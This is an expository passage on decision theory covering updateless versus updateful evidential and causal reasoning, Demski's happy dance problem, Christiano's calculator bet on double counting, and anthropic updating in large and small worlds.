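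Douven and Romeijn don't think the antecedent should always keep its probability when someone learns a conditional. In one example, Kate strongly doubts that Henry could shoot anyone, and an inspector tells her that if Henry robbed the jeweller, he also shot the jeweller. She reasonably becomes more confident that Henry isn't the robber. Douven and Romeijn conclude that choosing the right updating rule for a case may be an art.

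Updateless agents face the same difficulty, because sometimes the probability of an observation should depend on what the agent would do in response. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an agent that would leave the small box is more likely to find the large one full. Garrabrant points out that his rule rules this out. Under the rule, the value of doing a on seeing o is

P(o) · E(u | o and a) + P(not o) · E(u | not o).

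Only E(u | o and a) depends on the action, and updateful EDT maximises the same quantity. A single agent following the rule therefore makes the same choices as one that conditions on o, even though it never does so itself. It takes both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem. It also refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, because under the rule paying does not change its expected winnings on heads.

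Garrabrant suggests a possible fix for cases where Omega predicts the agent by running a copy of it. The agent could apply the rule to both instances at once, so that what one does can change the probability of what the other sees. He finds this unsatisfying because the agent would have to know in advance where all its copies are.

### The happy dance problem

Demski's *The Happy Dance Problem* (2017), which credits most of its ideas to Garrabrant, tests these definitions on a case with no predictor. An agent has a 50% chance of receiving money. If it gets the money, it can do a happy dance, which it finds embarrassing. Money without a dance is worth $1,000, money with a dance is worth $900, and no money is worth nothing. The prior gives a probability of 0.4 to money with a dance and 0.1 to money without one, so the agent is 80% sure that it would dance if it got the money.

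Dancing costs $100 and gains nothing, so the agent shouldn't dance. Conditioning on the material conditional gives the opposite answer. Conditioning on "no money, or I dance" rules out getting the money without dancing, which leaves a 44% chance of $900, for an expected value of $400. Conditioning on "no money, or I don't dance" leaves only a 17% chance of $1,000, for an expected value of about $167. Not dancing looks worse because the agent thought it was unlikely to do it. With these payoffs, an agent that uses the material conditional dances if its prior probability of dancing, given that it gets the money, is above about 54%.

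Garrabrant's rule keeps the chance of money at 50%, so dancing is worth $450 and not dancing is worth $500. That is correct here, but the rule fails with transparent boxes. Demski argues that a prior over observations, actions and utilities doesn't contain enough information to tell the two types of problem apart.

For example, suppose that in one version a coin decides whether the agent gets the money. In another, Omega gives the money to 80% of agents that would dance on receiving it and 20% of those that wouldn't. If 80% of agents in the coin version would dance, and 50% of agents in the Omega version would, the probabilities are:

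| | Coin decides | Omega decides |
|---|---|---|
| Money, would dance | 40% | 40% |
| Money, would not dance | 10% | 10% |
| No money, would dance | 40% | 10% |
| No money, would not dance | 10% | 40% |
| Value of being a dancer | $450 | $720 |
| Value of not being one | $500 | $200 |

In both versions, the agent gets the money and dances 40% of the time, gets it without dancing 10% of the time, and gets nothing otherwise. The versions differ only in what agents without the money would have done with it. The agent should dance in the Omega version but not in the coin version, so no rule that uses only these three probabilities can be right in both.

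Demski's solution adds what he calls observation counterfactuals, such as "If I saw the money, I would dance." He treats this statement as a fact about the agent's code, which can be true or false even if no money appears. If it is true and the money appears, the agent dances. The agent can condition on this fact in the ordinary way. In the coin version, the fact is independent of the money. In the Omega version, the two are correlated, and conditioning on the fact raises the chance of getting the money to 80%.

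It is unclear how the agent knows about the correlation. One could add a variable for the agent's policy and specify the probability of everything else given each policy. Demski regards this as cheating, because filling in those probabilities requires already knowing how to condition on a policy. He concedes that observation counterfactuals are almost as mysterious. The difficulty arises even if the agent is uncertain only about ordinary facts and not about mathematics.

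One reader of the post asked why an updateless agent would expect to dance when it presumably never will. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem with his example. An agent that learns from experience would correct a bad estimate of its own behaviour, but an updateless agent keeps its prior. He considers it particularly damning for such an agent to be wrong about itself.

Giving the agent accurate beliefs about itself doesn't fix the problem with the material conditional. If the agent is almost certain that it would dance, not dancing seems to guarantee that it won't get the money, so it dances. If it is almost certain that it wouldn't dance, dancing seems to guarantee that it won't get the money, so it doesn't dance. Both beliefs are self-fulfilling. The agent might select the better of the two, but Demski points out that it would then have to work out which belief its policy would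 bring about, and it can't do that from a probability distribution over actions and outcomes. He still defends the example as a warning about how not to define updateless decision theory, though he acknowledges that giving an agent probabilities for its own actions may be the underlying mistake.

### Policies with probability zero

If an agent is completely certain what it will do, it can't condition on doing anything else. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an accurate description of a deterministic world gives probability zero to every action the agent won't take, and conditional probabilities are undefined given events of probability zero. Evidential reasoning then can't compare the agent's actual choice with the alternatives.

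Choosing policies instead of actions doesn't solve this problem. If the agent's algorithm will select one policy, the statement that it selects another has probability zero, so Soares and Fallenstein expect the same problem in a version of updateless decision theory that conditions on policies. The problem also affects observation counterfactuals, since an agent that is certain it wouldn't dance can't condition on "if I saw the money, I would dance". Garrabrant's rule is also undefined if the agent is certain it won't do a on seeing o.

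Leaving the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do ensures that the conditional probabilities are defined. Soares and Fallenstein find this unsatisfactory because the improbable action may then provide irrelevant information. They imagine an agent that is almost certain to take a bad action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. Given that it takes the best action, it has probably been damaged and would pay a significant sum to have itself reset. The best action therefore looks bad, although it wouldn't cause any damage.

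They also consider an agent that searches for proofs about its policies instead of conditioning on them. For each outcome, from best to worst, it looks for a policy that it can prove would lead to that outcome, and it adopts the first one it finds. Impossible policies cause trouble here too, because a false assumption implies anything. Suppose the policies High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and the method is evaluating a program that always outputs Low. The method can prove that the program never outputs Med, and hence that if it did, the outcome would be 3. It may therefore recommend Med.

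Soares and Fallenstein report Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's result that this error doesn't occur if the program being evaluated is the proof-searching method itself. But they think the example still raises the question of what it means to ask what would happen if a program that always outputs Low chose High. They don't know of a satisfactory way to reason about such cases, and aren't sure that one exists.

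### Choosing a policy and ignoring the observation

An agent can also evaluate a policy with a causal model. A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and an intervention sets the value of a variable without changing its causes. The agent can evaluate an intervention even if it thinks the variable would be very unlikely to take that value otherwise.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) adds a node to a causal graph for the mechanism behind each variable. The mechanism behind a decision is the agent's decision rule, which is its policy in a problem with a single decision. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the rule affects the payoff both through what the agent does with the boxes it sees and through Omega's prediction, which determines whether the large box is full.

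With D for the decision, R for the rule and o for the observation, an agent might calculate any of four values:

| | Conditions on o | Does not condition on o |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses an action | E(u given D = a, o) | E(u given D = a) |
| Chooses a rule | E(u given R = π, o) | E(u given R = π) |

For EDT, "given" means conditioning on the action or rule, and for CDT it means intervening on it. Updateful theories choose an action and condition on the observation o, while updateless theories choose a rule and don't condition on o. MacDermott and colleagues argue that an agent must both choose a rule and not condition on o to act as it would have committed itself to act.

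An agent that stops conditioning on its observation but still chooses an action rather than a policy can't respond to what it sees. If the walker intervenes on her action without considering the barometer, she must either always carry the umbrella or never carry it. The better of these scores −1, compared with −0.62 for the best policy.

An agent that chooses a rule but still conditions on its observation usually acts as if it had chosen an action. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, once the agent sees that the large box is full, only the rule's instruction for a full box can affect the payoff, so the agent takes both boxes like any other updateful agent. MacDermott and colleagues find it somewhat difficult to construct a reasonable problem where choosing a rule instead of an action makes a difference after conditioning.

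The two approaches lead to the same act even in the symmetric version of counterfactual mugging, where the payoff on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails. After seeing heads, an agent that intervenes on its rule chooses "refuse on heads, pay on tails", which is worth $10,000, over always paying, which is worth $9,900. After seeing tails, it chooses "pay on heads, refuse on tails". It therefore refuses whichever way the coin lands and gets nothing, like an agent that follows CDT and chooses only an action.

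Choosing a rule after conditioning can matter if several decisions affect the same payoff. In Dai's coordination game, both copies exist whatever happens, so a copy that sees the number 1 can't rule anything out. Choosing a whole rule still helps it coordinate with the other copy. MacDermott and colleagues consider only problems with one decision variable.

Their framework also includes functional decision theory, which intervenes on the rule in a model where changing it changes every instance of the same algorithm. They compare it with an updateful version and with both versions of EDT and CDT:

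| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateful CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful functional theory | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional decision theory | One box | One box | Cooperate |

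With transparent boxes, the result depends only on whether the theory is updateless. If Omega is right 99% of the time, an agent that takes both boxes expects $11,000, and one that leaves the small box when the large one is full expects $990,010. In the twins' dilemma, the agent observes nothing before choosing, so being updateless makes no difference. The result depends on whether the agent takes its own choice to settle, or give evidence about, what its twin does.

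The graphs also show why it matters what Omega predicts. If Omega's prediction depended on the agent's actual decision, and the agent saw the prediction before deciding, the graph would contain a loop. An agent could then make Omega wrong every time by taking one box only when the million is missing. There is no loop if the prediction depends on the decision rule, for instance on what the agent would do if it saw a full box.

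An agent can use this kind of graph only if it already knows how its rule affects everything else, which is the information Demski said was missing. For updateless CDT, MacDermott and colleagues suggest obtaining it by randomly assigning rules to similar agents and observing the results, which would also provide data on rules that no agent would otherwise follow. Updateless EDT requires only knowledge of how rules and results are associated. Functional decision theory requires knowledge of what would happen if every instance of an algorithm behaved differently, and they say that nobody can yet explain how an agent could learn this, even in principle. They think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory, since the two seem to differ only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined.

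## The calculator bet: counting the same evidence twice, from 2021

In the betting problems with copies, planning and conditioning often disagreed because the agent made more decisions in some worlds than in others. *EDT with updating double counts* (Christiano, 2021) describes a case in which every world contains the same number of copies, nobody forgets anything, and there is no predictor. An agent that conditions on a calculator's answer and then follows EDT still accepts far longer odds than the calculator's reliability supports.

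### Two ways to value the bet

The agent is betting on a mathematical statement X, such as "139926 is a quadratic residue modulo 314159", which means some square number leaves a remainder of 139926 when divided by 314159. The agent can't work this out by hand, so it gives X a probability of 50%. Its calculator is right 99% of the time and errs at random. The calculator displays "true", and someone offers the agent a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if it is false.

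This is a bad bet for a person on her own. She should be 99% sure of X, so the bet's expected value is 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01. At that confidence, she should risk at most $99 to win $1.

Christiano makes four assumptions that change the answer:

1. The agent is impartial. It wants its copies to earn as much as possible in total.
2. The universe is so big that many copies of the agent face this same decision.
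3. The agent treats uncertainty about mathematics like uncertainty about anything else.
4. The agent is updateful and follows EDT.

Let N be the number of copies that face the decision. If X is true, 0.99N of them see "true", and if X is false, 0.01N do. All the copies that see "true" choose alike. If they accept, they win 0.99N dollars in total if X is true and lose 0.01N × 1,000 = 10N dollars if it is false. The agent has already raised its probability for X to 99%, so it values accepting at

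0.99 × 0.99N − 0.01 × 10N = +0.88N,

and it takes the bet. An agent that values the same totals by its prior gets

0.5 × 0.99N − 0.5 × 10N = −4.5N,

and refuses.

If the possible loss were $L instead of $1,000, the first agent would accept the bet up to L = 9,801 and the second up to L = 99. The first limit is 99² because conditioning on the display multiplies the odds of X by 99, and counting the copies multiplies the stakes by another 99, since 99 times as many copies see "true" when X is true as when it is false. The second agent only counts the copies, which is enough to make it bet like someone who is 99% sure of X.

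A bookmaker could turn the first agent's mistake into a certain loss. Before anyone reads a calculator, he offers every copy a bet that pays $5 if X is false and loses $4 if X is true. They all accept, because at a 50% probability of X the bet has an expected value of $0.50. He then offers the $1,000 bet to the copies that see "true". If X is true, the copies lose $4N on the first bet and win $0.99N on the second. If X is false, they win $5N on the first and lose $10N on the second.

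### Christiano's diagnosis

Christiano traces the problem to the agent using the display twice, once to revise its probability for X and again to work out how many copies are betting along with it. He considers the second use part of EDT, because an agent that cares about all its copies, and expects them to choose as it does, has to care twice as much about a world with twice as many of them. He therefore gives up revising the probability.

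Christiano thinks conditioning is less secure as a rule for forming beliefs than it seems, because the usual arguments for it are really about decisions. These arguments either count the observers who would have made the observation or appeal to Dutch books. An agent can use them to decide how to bet, or perhaps to predict what it will see next. In his view, they give little guidance on what an impartial agent should expect of the world when it adds up everyone's utility.

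People often use "belief" to mean the odds at which someone would bet. In this sense the updateless agent believes X at 99%, but that belief is an output of the expected utility calculation, not an input. The calculation instead uses the prior, which principles such as simplicity can help determine. Christiano similarly thinks of causes as useful descriptions of what happens inside good decision-making. On his view, an EDT agent has no real choice about whether to be updateless.

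One commenter objected that this isn't EDT, since the agent's utility depends on copies in different possible worlds with different outcomes. Another replied that the copies live on different planets in one big world, so their total winnings are part of a single outcome.

EDT and updateless theory still seem to disagree on Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Christiano tentatively attributes this to a difference in values. Suppose someone splits you into copies A and B, who will live in separate worlds, and gives each of you a button. If A presses, A loses $1 and B gains $2. If B presses, nothing happens. If neither of you knows which copy you are, pressing has an expected gain of $0.50, so an agent following any version of EDT presses. If you see the letter "A" before choosing, your choice depends on whether you care about B. An updateless agent cares about copies who saw something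 different, while an ordinary selfish agent does not.

Any two agents could gain by committing to care about each other, and Christiano points out that A and B are unusually well placed to do so because they start out the same. He is less sure about the case where only one of them exists. He finds it unclear in what sense A doesn't exist if B receives money because of what A decides.

### Changing the assumptions

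The double count needs both EDT and concern for the copies' total winnings. A CDT agent that has conditioned on the display considers only its own bet, which is worth −$9.01, and refuses. So does a selfish agent that follows EDT, and so does one that cares about its copies' average winnings per bet. The table gives the longest odds that different agents will accept after seeing "true":

| | Raises X to 99% | Leaves X at 50% |
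|---|---|---|
| EDT, cares about total winnings | 9,801:1 | 99:1 |
| CDT, or EDT with selfish values | 99:1 | 1:1 |

An agent in the bottom right cell ignores the calculator, so Christiano's advice would be disastrous for it. It could still reach 99:1 from the prior by choosing a whole policy, as the updateless agent does with the urn. A reply under his post therefore takes the argument to count against updating for all non-causal decision theories, and adds that CDT without commitments must update to behave sensibly in everyday cases.

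Christiano also counts only the copies that saw "true". He grants that the agent's choice may be linked to other people's, but says that this doesn't affect the result. A commenter's example suggests that it can. Suppose that copies that see "false" can bet against X on the same terms, and that all N copies bet on their own readings if the agent does. Then 0.99N copies win $1 and 0.01N lose $1,000 whether X is true or false, for a total of −$9.01N. The agent refuses even if it has conditioned, and the longest odds it accepts are 99:1. Because N linked bets are made in either case, counting them no longer repeats the evidence.

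A second commenter concluded that the whole problem comes from ignoring the copies that saw "false". With a prior of 50%, those copies are in the mirror image of the agent's situation, so the agent can predict what they will do. But this removes the double count only if somebody offers them the mirrored bet. If the only bets available are on X, they don't bet, and the double count returns. Linking choices across different observations doesn't always help either, since in Conitzer's coloured rooms such a link caused the loss.

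Lukas Finnveden reopened the dispute in spring 2026. He is sympathetic to EDT, but thinks combining it with updating leads to "dumb and surely-avoidable accounting errors". One participant answered that the agent's choice is also evidence about how similar people bet on other questions they know nothing about. If the agent's copies make the same kind of bet on just one unrelated statement, accepting is worth +0.88N on the agent's own question and −4.5N on the other, so an updateful EDT agent refuses.

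Finnveden granted that this might be right but found it unsatisfying. It works only because most decisions are a small part of a large universe. In the example, the agent would again accept the bet if the stakes on its own question were more than about five times those on the other. He suspected that EDT would recommend such exceptions whenever a decision was important and widespread enough.

### Are both counts legitimate?

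Some readers think the agent is right to accept. One commenter argues that the number of copies betting along with the agent is a further effect of its decision, which EDT is right to include. When all N copies bet on their own readings, some of them lose even if X is true. In Christiano's version those copies don't bet, so nobody loses if X is true, and the commenter considers this a real improvement in the odds.

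Under the prior, leaving out the copies that see "false" halves the expected loss from about 9N to 4.5N, but only because it halves the expected number of bets. The average loss per bet is the same in both versions.

A participant in the 2026 discussion defended the bet with an analogy. You are alone when you read the calculator, and it shows "true". Someone then makes N clones of you, with a 99% chance if the reading is correct and a 1% chance if it is wrong. You have two reasons to accept long odds, since X is probably true and you probably have many clones who will bet as you do. The participant thinks this looks like double counting only because both figures are 99%. With a calculator that is right 90% of the time, and cloning chances of 80% and 20%, you would accept odds of up to about 9 × 4, or 36:1, which seems unobjectionable.

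The prior supports this reasoning in the cloning case. For large N, a policy of betting on "true" wins about 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.99N and loses about 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01N × L, and these are equal at L = 9,801. But the cloning case contains two separate chance events, the reading and the cloning. In the calculator bet, the proportion of copies that see "true" is the calculator's reliability again. Whether the 99% comes from many independent readings or from a single random event changes which policy is best, though the participant thinks it shouldn't matter. An updateless agent accepts odds of up to 9,801:1 in the cloning case and up to 99:1 in the calculator bet.

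Another reply is that our intuition that 9,801:1 is absurd may be unreliable. Finnveden calls these situations mundane, but the bet requires a universe full of copies who face the same choice. We may always have lived in such a universe, but nobody has experienced the results of many copies acting together.

### A lottery with copies

Finnveden thinks another case is worse for EDT combined with the self-indication update. An agent cares only about how much money a certain charity receives. It can give the charity $10 or spend the money on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. It can also cheaply create up to 1,000 copies of itself in any state of mind it chooses.

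The agent considers a plan to "buy and copy". It will buy the ticket and do nothing more if it loses. If it wins, it will donate the $100 and then create 1,000 copies of itself, each in exactly the state the agent is in now, wondering whether to adopt this plan.

If the agent adopts the plan, 1,001 instances of it will have its present experience if the ticket wins, but only one will if the ticket loses. The self-indication update weights the two cases by these numbers, so the probability of winning, given the plan, is

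(0.01 × 1,001) / (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 10.01/11 = 91%.

The agent values the plan at $91 and prefers it to donating $10. Under the prior, the plan is worth $1, and the charity gets nothing 99 times out of 100.

The extra copies don't donate anything, so the agent isn't counting any winnings twice. The plan looks good because adopting it would be evidence that the agent is already one of the copies made after a win. Under the minimal update, the chance of winning stays at 1%, because somebody has the agent's present experience whether the ticket wins or loses. Finnveden considers the example a fairly decisive argument against EDT with self-indication, though he allows that some adjustment might save it. A later addition to the *EDT with updating double counts* discussion extends the idea to EDT with self-sampling by combining the lottery with a Dutch book, an approach credited to Vivek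 Hebbar.

One participant in the 2026 discussion agreed that buying the ticket is a mistake, but blamed EDT. EDT recommends whichever action would be the best news, and the plan to make copies is good news about the ticket even though the plan can't affect it. A theory that judges the plan by what it would bring about, such as functional decision theory, would recommend donating the $10. Another participant knew of no case where EDT makes this kind of mistake without a self-locating update, and suggested that the combination of the two was to blame.

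The first participant raised the XOR blackmail problem. An honest and perfect predictor sends you a letter asking for money if either a disaster has struck your house or you will pay, but not both. Once you have the letter, paying guarantees that there has been no disaster, so EDT recommends paying. But a policy of paying doesn't make disasters less common. It only costs you money when your house is fine. An EDT agent that chooses its policy using the prior refuses to pay, just as it would refuse the lottery ticket.

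DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* accepts EDT's advice to pay when the letter arrives. Given that a perfect predictor sent it, you can't refuse and then find that your house is fine. If you foresee such letters, you can commit in advance not to pay. DiGiovanni thinks schemes like the copying lottery are no worse for EDT than this, however strange their practical consequences seem.

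### Available actions and earlier commitments

DiGiovanni replies to the Dutch books in the same way. In the case of Briggs's bets against a Beauty who follows EDT with the self-indication update, he asks what she can actually choose between, and when. If she can commit herself on Sunday, she has four plans, which she values by Sunday's probabilities:

| Plan | Expected value on Sunday |
|---|---|
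| Accept only the Sunday bet | 1.5e |
| Accept nothing | 0 |
| Accept both | −5 + 3e |
| Accept only the bets on waking | −5 + 1.5e |

If she can commit, she commits to accepting only the Sunday bet, as an updateless Beauty would. If she can't, she never gets to choose between whole plans. On waking, she expects to gain from the second bet whether or not she took the first, and DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to refuse it. The two bets are a bad combination, but that doesn't show that accepting the second is a mistake. By the same reasoning, a copy with a calculator can commit, before reading the display, to refusing the $1,000 bet, and can accept the bet if it had no chance to commit.

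An updateless critic can object that if Beauty would bind herself on Sunday to bet as if she had never updated, she seems to have no reason to trust the update when she isn't bound. DiGiovanni answers that EDT compares only available actions. A commitment removes some actions, so keeping it is compatible with having updated beliefs. His position resembles Brian Hedden's defence of "time-slice rationality", the view that what is rational for you now doesn't depend on how your present choices fit with your earlier ones.

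Someone might also hold, as a basic principle, that we should make the choices that are best according to the prior. DiGiovanni admits that he can't refute this, but he points out that the Dutch book then persuades only people who already accept the principle. He doesn't see why he should give weight to a world where the coin landed the other way, since that world doesn't exist. This is also why he thinks you should commit to paying in counterfactual mugging if you can, but needn't pay if you find yourself in it without having committed. Demski thinks such an agent is in conflict with itself.

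One reader argued that updating will become rare. An agent that expects its later self to know more won't want to fix every choice in advance, so it will do better to make itself updateless. Its successors will then be updateless too, and it would be odd if updating were the correct way to form beliefs but almost nobody did it. DiGiovanni replied that the agent should adopt the prior it has when it makes the change, so it keeps everything it has learnt by then. He added that no predecessor ever bound him, so he isn't surprised that what is best for him differs from what is best for agents who were bound.

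The reader then asked why he should stop at that prior. If he had understood the matter at 15, he would have made the same resolution with an earlier prior, and he could act now as if he had. From his present point of view, DiGiovanni sees no mistake to correct. An updateless agent therefore still has to choose a prior, a problem No-mega had already raised for counterfactual mugging.

### Beliefs that don't depend on bets

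DiGiovanni also rejects the idea that beliefs must be justified by betting. He thinks an agent should first use principles it finds plausible to work out how confident it is in various hypotheses, and then choose what looks best. He asks us to imagine an agent that makes only one decision in its life, with no bookmakers and no long run of similar cases. It would be strange to conclude that any beliefs would be acceptable. Christiano himself uses principles such as simplicity to choose between priors, and DiGiovanni sees no good reason not to use such principles to choose between update rules too.

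DiGiovanni adds that the double counting happens only under EDT, and only if the agent cares about its copies. If double counting were a reason not to update, someone unsure whether to follow EDT or CDT would also have to be unsure whether to update, and someone who became more selfish would have to revise her view of X. He knows of no other subject on which our beliefs about the world should depend on our values in this way.

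A reader agreed that this would be bizarre but took it as a sign that either EDT or the update must be wrong. He compared the situation to making purple paint. You can add the red before or after the blue, but if you add it both times, the result isn't purple. Likewise, Beauty can allow for her extra awakening in her probabilities or in her stakes, but not in both. DiGiovanni rejects the comparison because an update rule is about what the world is like, while a decision theory is about what to do. He also never set out to match the odds that look best in advance.

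Christiano's account avoids some of the strangeness. The prior for X is 50% whatever the agent cares about. EDT with impartial values and CDT with updating both recommend betting up to 99:1, so a person who moves from one to the other can bet the same way and only describes the calculation differently. But this won't satisfy someone who wants to know whether X is true, apart from any bet. When the calculator shows "true", she will want to conclude that X is very probably true, and the updateless calculation includes that claim only as a description of her odds.

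### Exploiting an agent that does not update

DiGiovanni argues that even if betting were the right test, EDT with the minimal update would not reliably pass it. Conitzer's coloured-rooms example shows this for people who choose alike after seeing different things. DiGiovanni adds a case where people see the same thing but may choose differently. Ten people close their eyes. God picks one of them at random and tosses a fair coin. Only that person gets a red jacket if the coin lands heads, but all ten do if it lands tails. Each person in red can then accept a deal that pays $(1 + C) on heads and costs $1 on tails.

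If everyone in red accepts, the group's expected gain is 0.5 × (1 + C) − 0.5 × 10, which is negative if C is below 9. Suppose you are in red and use the minimal update, which leaves heads at 50% because somebody wears red either way. You know the others reason as you do, but unconscious differences might lead them to choose differently. If your accepting raises the probability that each of them accepts by 1/2, then the expected loss associated with your accepting on tails is 1 + 9 × 1/2 = $5.50. If C is 6, you value the deal at 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 5.5 = $0.75 and accept. If everyone in red does this, the group's expected loss is $1.50. If you were selfish, you would value the deal at $3.

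The self-indication update leads to the opposite mistake here. It lowers the probability of heads to 1/11, so with the same link between choices, you would refuse any deal with C below 54, including the good ones between 9 and 54.

An updateless agent gets the right limit. Before anyone sees a jacket, a policy of accepting when in red raises the expected number of people who accept by 5.5 on tails. On heads it raises this number by a tenth as much, 0.55, because only one of the ten wears red. The policy is therefore worth

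0.5 × 0.55 × (1 + C) − 0.5 × 5.5,

which is zero at C = 9. A stronger or weaker link would change both terms in the same proportion, so the limit would stay at 9. A commenter on Christiano's post concluded from Conitzer's result that EDT shouldn't go with any updating on observations. DiGiovanni can accept these calculations without changing his mind, because he denies that someone who already knows she is wearing red has to choose as if she didn't.

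## Large worlds and small worlds

In Christiano's calculator bet, an agent that follows EDT and uses the minimal update behaves exactly like an updateless agent. A commenter on his post explained why the two agree in this case but not in every case. In a large world, someone always makes the agent's observation, so the minimal update can't rule anything out and the agent is updateless by default. In a small or sufficiently deterministic world, the update can rule out some possibilities. This doesn't usually change what the agent does, because its choice usually has no effects in the worlds ruled out. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is an exception.

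Another commenter doubted that randomness could stop the agent from ruling out worlds, and argued that if the calculator shows "no", the agent can eliminate every world in which it sees "yes". That would be right if "it" referred to a particular person whom the agent could identify in each world without knowing what that person sees. But the minimal update treats "I see 'no'" as "someone sees 'no'", and in a large world someone sees "no" whatever the right answer is.

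### From one observer to a thousand

The claim can be made exact. Suppose N people each read a calculator that is right 99% of the time, and the calculators err independently. If each person sees "true" with probability p, the probability that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^N,

because (1 − p)^N is the probability that all N see something else. Neal uses the same formula for a coin-tossing experiment in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*.

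Here p is 0.99 if the statement X is true and 0.01 if it is false. An agent that sees "true" and uses the minimal update therefore multiplies the odds of X by (1 − 0.01^N)/(1 − 0.99^N). The second column below shows the result when the agent starts from even odds. The next two columns show the expected number of people who see "true", given that someone does. The last two show the longest odds at which an EDT agent would bet on X if it cares about everyone's total winnings and expects everyone who sees "true" to choose as it does.

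| N | Odds of X after the minimal update | Number who see "true" if X is true | Number who see "true" if X is false | Longest odds accepted, minimal update | Longest odds accepted, self-indication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99:1 | 1 | 1 | 99:1 | 99:1 |
| 10 | 10.5:1 | 9.9 | 1.05 | 99:1 | 900:1 |
| 100 | 1.6:1 | 99 | 1.6 | 99:1 | 4,926:1 |
| 1,000 | 1.00004:1 | 990 | 10 | 99:1 | 8,918:1 |

An agent on its own becomes 99% sure of X and has only its own bet to consider. An agent among a thousand people learns almost nothing about X, but it expects 99 times as many winners if X is true as losers if X is false. For group sizes in between, part of the evidence changes the agent's beliefs and the rest changes the stakes. The two effects always multiply to 99 because the probability that someone sees "true", multiplied by the expected number who do if someone does, is Np, where N is the number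 of people and p is each person's chance of seeing "true". The ratio of 0.99N to 0.01N doesn't depend on N.

The self-indication update already weights each world by the number of people who see "true", and EDT then counts those people again. With only one person, this double counting does not occur. As N grows, the longest acceptable odds approach the 9,801:1 of Christiano's example. The self-sampling update gives the same results here because every world contains N observers.

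CDT works poorly with the minimal update in a large world. A CDT agent considers only its own bet, so it would bet at 99:1 odds if it were alone but at little better than even odds among a thousand people. A selfish EDT agent would do the same.

### When the ruled-out worlds still matter

The ex ante value of a policy has two parts:

EU(π) = P(someone sees o) · E(u | someone sees o) + P(nobody sees o) · E(u | nobody sees o).

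An agent that uses the minimal update keeps only the expected utility in the first part. Ignoring the rest is harmless in the calculator bet, because nobody bets in a world where nobody sees "true", and the agent's policy doesn't affect how likely anyone is to see it. Either condition can fail when there is a predictor. In counterfactual mugging, what the agent would do on seeing tails affects how much it gets in the world where nobody sees tails. With transparent boxes, what the agent would do on seeing a full box affects how likely it is to see one.

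Suppose Omega is right 99% of the time, and agents always take the small box when the large one is empty. In a small world with one agent, seeing that the large box is full rules out the possibility that it is empty, so the agent takes both boxes for the extra $1,000.

Now suppose there are 1,000 such agents, each with a separate pair of boxes, and Omega's errors are independent. Every agent wants to maximise the group's total winnings. One of them sees that its large box is full. It can't rule out that they would all take both boxes, because Omega's mistakes would still fill about ten of the large ones. If it takes both boxes, it should expect the others to be disposed to do the same, for a total of about $11 million. If it leaves the small box, it should expect about 990 full boxes and a total of about $990 million. It therefore leaves the small box. An updateless agent would calculate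 the same totals from the prior.

With these payoffs, even two agents are enough to make leaving the small box the better policy. When one agent sees a full box, the contents of the other's box still depend on their shared policy. Leaving the small box is worth about $1.98 million in total, and taking both boxes is worth about $1.01 million.

The size of the group would not help if Omega made one prediction for everyone and filled either all the boxes or none. An agent that saw a full box would then know that every box was full and that taking both would gain each agent another $1,000. A selfish agent takes both boxes in any of these cases, because it sees that its own box is full.

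Counterfactual mugging changes similarly. If Omega tossed a separate coin for each of 1,000 people, someone who saw tails would expect about half of them to have seen heads. If she had impartial values, she could pay for the sake of people who actually exist, since a policy of paying would gain the group about $4.95 million. Nesov ruled out this reason for paying by stipulating that the coin lands tails in almost all quantum branches.

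### Disbelief or indifference

An agent might rule out a world because it no longer believes in that world, or because it doesn't care what happens there. One advocate of updateless choice devised a case in which both interpretations lead to bad advice.

You wake from suspended animation in the year 2100. Humanity has either flourished or wiped itself out, and the two outcomes were equally likely beforehand. Omega hands you a button only if humanity has flourished and Omega predicted that you would press it, or if humanity is gone and Omega predicted that you wouldn't. Pressing the button harms you and does nothing else.

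Suppose a flourishing humanity is worth 1,000, pressing the button costs 1, and Omega is right 99% of the time. If you condition on having the button, pressing it makes you 99% sure that humanity has flourished, for an expected utility of 989. Not pressing it makes you 1% sure, for an expected utility of 10. You therefore press it, as if you could save humanity by hurting yourself, although, as in XOR blackmail, the costly act is good news about something it can't affect. Under the prior, a policy of pressing has an expected utility of 499.5 and a policy of not pressing has 500, because humanity has a 50% chance of flourishing under either policy.

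Suppose you keep the prior but give zero utility to every world in which you don't receive the button. Pressing is worth 494.5 and not pressing is worth 5, so you still press. Both values are half the earlier ones because the probability of receiving the button is 0.5 under either policy. Disbelief and indifference always lead to the same choice if the policy doesn't affect the probability of the observation.

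Conditioning on an observation and giving zero utility to worlds that contradict it can lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. An agent that conditions on seeing the large box full takes both boxes. An agent that gives zero utility to any world where the large box is empty values leaving the small box at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both at 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010. It leaves the small box because it wants to be in a world it cares about.

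But this choice depends on where zero lies on the agent's utility scale. Subtracting $2,000,000 from every payoff would not normally change what an agent prefers. If it is subtracted only in the worlds with a full box, however, and the others stay at zero, leaving the small box is worth −$990,000 and taking both is worth −$9,990, so the agent now takes both boxes. An indifferent agent therefore needs a view about how good a world is compared with one in which it doesn't make the observation. Ordinary conditioning requires no such comparison, which is one reason the inventor of the button case rejects indifference as an account of updating. Someone might really have an indifferent agent's preferences, but she could then be updateless and build them into her utility function.

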